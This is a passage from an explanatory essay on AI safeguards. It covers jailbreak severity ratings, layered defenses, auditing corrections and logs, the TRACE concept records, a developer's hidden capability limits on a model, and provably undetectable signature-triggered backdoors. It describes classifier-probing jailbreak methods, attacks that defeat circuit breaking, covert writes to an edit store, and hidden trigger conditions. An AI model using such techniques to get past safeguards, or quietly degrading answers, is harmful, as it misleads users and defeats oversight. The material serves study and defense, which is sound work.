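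Fable 5.1 restored some of the lost usefulness in September. Anthropic reports that it blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 and resists an automated attacker about equally well. It also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Part of the improvement therefore comes from blocking fewer kinds of requests rather than from identifying harmful ones more accurately. Fable 5.1 permits much of what the bypass had unlocked in June.

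Outside testers had little success against Fable 5.1. One company sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. It obtained a working exploit in four sessions, but never from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). According to Anthropic, the safeguards are equally robust. If so, the trade-off between *f* and *m* in the cost formula has improved considerably, but as with the biology classifier, the drop in blocks alone can't show this. Anthropic's test of how many harmful examples the gate catches wouldn't show further improvement either,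 because Fable 5.1 had already reached the maximum score.

### Why the breadth of a bypass matters

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious a bypass has to be before anyone should act on it. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for four properties:

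- capability gain, or how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond other available tools
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn of it

A bypass that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Breadth matters because a serious attack usually takes several steps. Suppose an attack needs five kinds of help, and the gate misses 10% of requests for each. If the attacker tries each once and the errors are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 1 in 100,000. A narrow bypass that always works for one kind raises that chance only to 1 in 10,000. A universal bypass that makes the gate miss 90% of requests for each kind raises it to 59%.

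These odds are too optimistic for the defender because real attackers can try again. That is one reason to monitor accounts as well as individual requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company keeps customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The company doubts that anyone in the industry can currently prevent every bypass, so it aims to make universal bypasses very difficult to find and to shut down successful attacks quickly.

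The breadth of a bypass also affects how easily a developer can repair the gate. Retraining on examples of a narrow bypass may be enough, as it largely was for the one Amazon reported. A universal bypass exploits a more general weakness in the gate, which may remain after the known examples are blocked.

The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. If a bypass had helped someone discover Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software, before it became public in December 2021, it would have been rated much higher than a bypass with the same result today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. If there is no capability gain, Anthropic stops scoring at CJS-0. Judging by Anthropic's own account, the Amazon findings would probably belong at or near that level. The rule makes sense for judging harm, but a bypass can get a lower rating because competitors' models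 have improved, even if the gate is as weak as before. A developer also has an interest in how its own failures are rated, which is a good reason for outsiders to do the scoring.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

As with two gates, adding another layer helps most when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Gates, refusal training and data filtering have different weaknesses. A gate fails when it doesn't recognize a request, refusal training fails when a prompt gets the model to answer anyway, and filtering fails when the user can supply the missing knowledge. The model may therefore still refuse a request disguised well enough to get past a gate, and if it does try to help, it may lack the knowledge to do so.

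O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking. The combination resisted two kinds of attack, including one that puts worked examples in the prompt, better than either method alone. The main gap in filtering is that a model can still use dangerous passages in the prompt, and circuit breaking prevented this. But none of the defenses held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied such passages. The fine-tuning defeated circuit breaking, and the passages provided the information that filtering had removed.

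That combined attack requires the ability to retrain the model and choose its prompts, which anyone who downloads the weights has. A chat user can supply documents but can't remove circuit breaking, so against that user the two layers still compensate for each other's weaknesses.

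## Checking what a correction did

Suppose a tenant complains that a chatbot wouldn't say whether a landlord could keep a deposit and recommended a lawyer instead. The company knows it has a correction for legal advice, but not whether the correction caused this reply. To find out and decide what to do, it has to determine whether the correction acted on this input and, if so, why, whether someone outside the company could have discovered it, and whether the company can undo it. The answers depend on how the correction was designed.

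| Question | Gate with a log | Always-on steering vector | Stored edit | Changed weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it act? | The log shows each firing | Yes, on every input | The log shows which entry matched | Yes, on every input |
| Why? | Its score passed the threshold, for reasons that may be unclear | It has no condition | The question resembled the entry | It has no explicit condition |
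| Can an outsider discover it? | Easily, if the system notifies the user | By comparing replies with the unsteered model's | By asking a question that matches | By comparing old and new weights, if both are public |
| Can the company undo it? | Switch off the gate | Stop adding the vector | Delete the entry | Restore a saved copy |

Knowing that an always-on correction applies to every input doesn't help the tenant much, because the uncorrected model might also have recommended a lawyer. The most direct test is to run the same request with and without the correction, using the same random numbers to pick tokens. The company can switch off a gate, a steering vector or a stored edit, but it needs a copy of the old weights to undo a change to a weight matrix. Somebody still has to judge whether the advice changed or only the wording.

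Keeping logs can also compromise privacy. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for up to two years, instead of the usual 30 days, if its classifiers flag a violation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this policy, as it uses all other Claude models under rules that allow no data retention.

### Records that don't match what ran

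A log is reliable only if it comes from the code that produced the answer. In an audit of INLAY, the editor that stores each fact as a row outside the model, Singh found a case where a log from other code would have been unreliable. INLAY has a check meant to stop an edit about where the Space Needle is from firing on a question about how tall it is. In a separate test program, this check cut the rate of these wrong firings from 97% to 67%. But the function that wrote INLAY's answers skipped the check, so it was off throughout the published RippleEdits comparison.

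After Singh fixed the bug, INLAY's overall score rose only from 0.225 to 0.228 on GPT-J and from 0.287 to 0.289 on Qwen2.5-7B. The published results were therefore about right, but the check barely improved real answers, which the test program had not shown.

Singh ran into a similar problem with a software library for model editing. With one setting, the library restored the original weights after each edit, so any test that followed would have scored the unedited model. The library's own check also overstated how many edits worked. It reported that 141 of WISE's 147 edits had succeeded, but the edited model gave the new answer to only 98 of the questions. Singh attributes the gap to WISE's router, which has to choose the side memory when the model answers.

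### Undoing a correction

Storing corrections outside the model makes them easy to undo. Deleting a row from INLAY removes its edit exactly, and when the gate doesn't activate, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. A company can verify this by running both versions and comparing their outputs. Singh suggests that such a design could help companies comply with laws that let people have their data deleted, because no trace of the edit remains in the weights.

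This guarantee covers the correction but not what the model learned in training. Deleting a row that contains someone's new address removes that address, but if the row was there to hide an old address that the model had memorized, the old address comes back. The guarantee also doesn't make the stored answers right. When INLAY's gate matches a question to the wrong row, the user gets a confident wrong answer with no sign of the error.

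Rows are also easy to add. INLAY writes one in 5 to 15 milliseconds, and Singh warns that an intruder could use the store to spread misinformation and easily hide it unless the company logs every write. Changing the weights takes more equipment and usually leaves a trail. Exact deletion could help the intruder, who could add a row, let it affect answers for a day and then remove it. The log therefore has to be kept where people with access to the store can't change it.

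A company can undo a weight edit by restoring a saved copy of the model, but it then loses every later edit too. Subtracting a single edit doesn't fully work either. Suppose the company edits the Space Needle's location and then the Seattle Aquarium's, using the simple version of ROME's update. Call the first update Δ₁, the aquarium's key *k*₂ and its new value *v*₂. ROME calculates the aquarium's update from a matrix that already contains Δ₁. If the company later subtracts Δ₁, the matrix no longer returns *v*₂ for the aquarium but

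*v*₂ − Δ₁*k*₂

The error, Δ₁*k*₂, is how much the Space Needle edit had changed the output for the aquarium. With the two-number keys from the earlier example, (3, 4) and (5, 0), it equals 60% of the change made for the Space Needle. To remove the older edit without this error, the company would have to subtract both updates and then make the aquarium edit again. After thousands of edits, it might have to redo nearly all of them.

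LoRA fine-tuning is easier to reverse if the company keeps the small trained addition in a separate file, because it can then stop using the file, much as it would stop adding a steering vector.

### Concept records in TRACE

A gate's log might show that a request scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't explain the 0.83. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system, published in October 2026, that keeps a more detailed record. It works on replies as the model writes them:

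1. From the hidden states of thousands of harmful and safe replies, the researchers learn 800 recurring patterns, which they call concepts. TRACE assigns each new token to the concept nearest to its hidden state.
2. Each concept has a harmfulness score between −1 and 1, which depends on how many of the training replies containing it were harmful.
3. A small network reads the tokens in order and estimates the risk that the reply is harmful.
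4. If a token's concept has a positive score, TRACE rotates the hidden state in the direction that leads from this concept to a similar benign one. Like GUARD-IT, it keeps the state's length the same.
5. TRACE saves the sequence of concepts and the running risk. For every edit, it also saves the harmful concept and the benign target.

The score starts from a smoothed share of harmful replies, which keeps rare concepts from getting extreme values:

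*p* = (*H* + 10*r*) / (*N* + 10)

Here *N* is the number of training replies that contain the concept, *H* is how many of those are harmful, and *r* is the share of harmful replies in the whole training set. If *p* is above *r*, the score is (*p* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). For example, if 30% of all replies are harmful and a concept appears in 90 replies, 60 of them harmful, *p* is 0.63 and the score is 0.47. TRACE rotates the hidden state further for concepts with higher scores. If the highest score is 0.94 and the strength setting is 0.75, it rotates the hidden state by about 38% of the angle between it and the steering direction.

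Garg and colleagues tested TRACE on three models with about 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B with prompts from the WildGuard dataset, TRACE cut harmful replies from 87% to 31% for prompts that had originally produced them. Refusals barely rose, from 24.8% to 25.4%, for prompts that had originally produced safe replies. CAST cut harmful replies slightly more, to 28%, but nearly doubled refusals for those prompts, to 49%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some of TRACE's effect may come from making the text worse.

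According to the saved records, TRACE was much less selective than the refusal rates suggest. It edited at least one token in 283 of the 284 harmful cases, but also in 1,081 of the 1,441 safe ones. The safe cases accounted for 42% of all edits, although TRACE edited only about 11% of the tokens in them, compared with 63% in the harmful cases. Many of the edits in safe cases may have made no difference to the user, but a developer who looked only at refusals would not have known about them.

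#### Whether the records explain anything

The concepts start out as numbers. To name them, Garg and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 25 excerpts in which a concept occurred and asked for the common pattern. They did this three times with different excerpts and kept a name only if at least two runs agreed. This produced names, such as "Instructional guides for cyberattacks and data exploitation", for 422 of the 796 concepts common enough to test. Only 7.9% of edits had names for both the harmful concept and its target, so a reviewer would find at least one unnamed number in most edits.

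The table shows what the records contained for correct and incorrect detections. The last three columns give the average percentage of a record's concepts that fall into each category. The remaining concepts were neutral or ambiguous.

| Reply | Number | Harmful concepts | Benign concepts | No agreed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, detected | 251 | 5.95 | 1.01 | 75.75 |
| Safe, wrongly flagged | 65 | 4.95 | 1.31 | 76.34 |
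| Harmful, missed | 33 | 1.66 | 8.34 | 64.85 |
| Safe, not flagged | 1,376 | 0.23 | 26.60 | 41.65 |

Records of false alarms look almost the same as records of correct detections, so a reviewer can see that the gate fired on its usual kind of pattern but can't tell from the record whether it was right. The records can still help developers improve the gate. Wrongly flagged replies often contained instructional, educational or fictional framing that also appears in harmful replies, which suggests adding more harmless examples with such framing to the training data.

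A record of concepts explains TRACE's edits more fully than its detections. TRACE edits a token because of its concept number. For detections, the network also reads the hidden state and carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the same concepts could lead to different risk estimates. Gemini added the concept names afterward, so they play no part in either decision, and Garg and colleagues caution that the names don't establish what caused a prediction or an edit. To test whether a concept affects a detection, an auditor could change the concept assigned to a token and see whether the risk estimate changes.

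An edit can be a mistake even when the record of its cause is accurate. A concept counts as harmful because it often appears in harmful replies. If numbered steps were common in those replies, TRACE might also edit the steps of a pancake recipe. A reviewer who could read the record would then know what to fix.

The timing in the records can mislead too. TRACE combines small risks from every token so far:

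*R* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₜ)

where *q*₁ to *q*ₜ are the risks added by the individual tokens. If every token adds 0.5%, *R* passes 0.5 at the 139th token, although that token is no more suspicious than the others.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

All these records are for people inside the company. Users learn that a correction has acted only if the system tells them. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a correction designed to weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The model's 319-page system card, published on June 9, disclosed the correction in one section.

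*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the day after the release, reproduces the original passage. The safeguards covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and chips for machine learning. They would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and expected them to change little else about the model's behavior. In the launch announcement, Anthropic left these safeguards out, listed only the gates for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised that users would always know when one of those gates fired.

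Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up AI developers whose safeguards were weaker than its own. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but those terms mainly restrain people who intend to follow them.

Researchers and developers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, protested within hours. The next day, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests now get the same visible fallback or block as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic amended the system card on June 11. The new version describes the fallback, records the change in a changelog and mentions that the earlier safeguards modified Claude's capabilities at run time.

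The amended card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5, a side effect that outsiders could not have seen. Anthropic then tracked such signs in the model's text and hidden states, and says the version it launched did not increase them.

#### The case for hiding a gate

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic explained why it used an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said that an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

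Probing works because every visible block gives an attacker information. The UK AI Security Institute has published a method, called boundary-point jailbreaking, that repeatedly changes a prompt according to whether the classifier flagged it. An answer that is only somewhat worse gives such a method much less information, so a hidden gate might need a smaller safety margin. In the earlier example, where harmful requests scored at least 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.3 might be enough if attackers can't tell when they have lowered their scores far enough. The higher threshold would affect fewer harmless requests.

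Anthropic's later statements fit this reasoning. When it made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. One commenter on the post about the silent safeguards reported being switched to Opus 4.8 as a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said that the quality of the work was high and that they knew about the switch only because of the notice.

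But it is unclear how much protection secrecy adds. The post's author asks why Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, if hiding works better. Another commenter expected a government-backed rival to learn to recognize the weakened answers within hours. Someone else doubted this, because a rival who had never seen the full model's work would have nothing to compare them with. Honest researchers also lack this comparison, which is why a hidden correction is a problem for them.

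#### The objections about trust and research

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the policy made it impossible to trust the best available model for work on building models. Lambert had no such objection to the visible gates for cybersecurity and biology, which can frustrate users but don't mislead them. Lambert welcomed Anthropic's quick reversal but considered the broken trust only partly repaired.

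Understanding AI reports that critics also worried secret restrictions would keep academics from measuring the model properly. Suppose a model solves 80% of engineering tasks normally and 50% when a hidden correction is active. If the correction acts on a third of the tasks, a researcher would measure 70% and publish that as the model's ability. With a visible fallback, the researcher can count the affected tasks. Anthropic's own card does this for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark on which Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. According to the card, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished them.

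Hidden false positives are also harder to correct. When a visible gate blocks harmless requests, users complain, and the developers learn where it goes wrong. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that with a hidden gate, Anthropic would have lost this information and much of its incentive to improve the gate, and that the gate's scope could have grown without outsiders noticing. The author asked many friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the safeguards, and almost none could tell. People who work near a hidden gate's boundary may therefore distrust every answer they get, including those the gate didn't affect.

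Anthropic's claim about narrow targeting may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check the 0.03% figure. The critics' argument doesn't depend on that figure, because they objected to being unable to tell whether they were affected.

### How many requests an outsider would need to test

People learned about the hidden safeguards because Anthropic disclosed them. Finding them by testing would have been much harder. If a correction affects a share *q* of requests, the chance that a random sample of *n* requests contains at least one affected case is

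1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for *q* = 0.0003, or 0.03%. The last column assumes that the tester recognizes only one affected answer in ten, because a slightly weaker answer looks much like an ordinary bad one.

| Requests sampled | Every affected case recognized | One in ten recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Even these odds require a random sample of all traffic, which only Anthropic could draw. If every organization sent the same number of requests and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, the correction would act on 30% of those organizations' requests. A laboratory outside that group could check millions of its own requests and find none that were affected. An auditor with access to the traffic of 1,000 randomly chosen organizations would have a 63% chance of including at least one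 affected organization.

A tester who suspects that a correction applies to a particular subject can do much better by writing requests about that subject. It is then hard to show that the answers are worse than they should be. If the correction lowers the success rate on a kind of task from 80% to 70%, a standard calculation shows that the tester needs about 290 tasks with the correction and 290 without it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Outsiders seldom have access to a version of the AI without the correction.

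Developers face a similar problem when they look for their own gate's misses. In the example from the cost formula, the gate misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a million, leaving them among about 989,000 unflagged requests. A reviewer reading 10,000 of these at random would expect to find one miss. Saving the scores of unflagged requests makes the search easier, because the reviewer can start with those just below the threshold, although a well-disguised request may score far below it.

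An always-on correction is easier to detect than a context-conditional one because, if it changes every answer, any sample of answers will include its effects. Goldman mentions that earlier in 2026, Anthropic faced a wave of complaints after quietly changing its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse. But a change that people notice may still be hard to trace to its cause. Someone who noticed the political shifts that Siu and colleagues measured would have little reason to suspect steering against hallucination, and someone who had never used the earlier version might think the model had always behaved that way.

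### A limit on what testing can find

Anyone can trigger a correction gated on AI development by asking about AI development. A developer who wanted to hide the condition completely could tie it to a secret instead. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a condition hidden this way can evade any practical amount of testing.

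One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The modified model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. An outsider who can only send inputs and read the answers can't find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power.

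Someone who could read the model's weights and code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They proved that the result looks like an honestly trained model even to someone who has its weights and training data. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve, and it covers simple models built on random features, not large language models.

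Neither construction would work as a correction for ordinary users, because a correction has to respond to requests that people write, and testers can write those too. Testing can show that a model has a hidden condition, but the theorem implies that no number of queries can establish that it has none. To rule one out, an auditor would have to examine how the company trained the model and what code runs alongside it.
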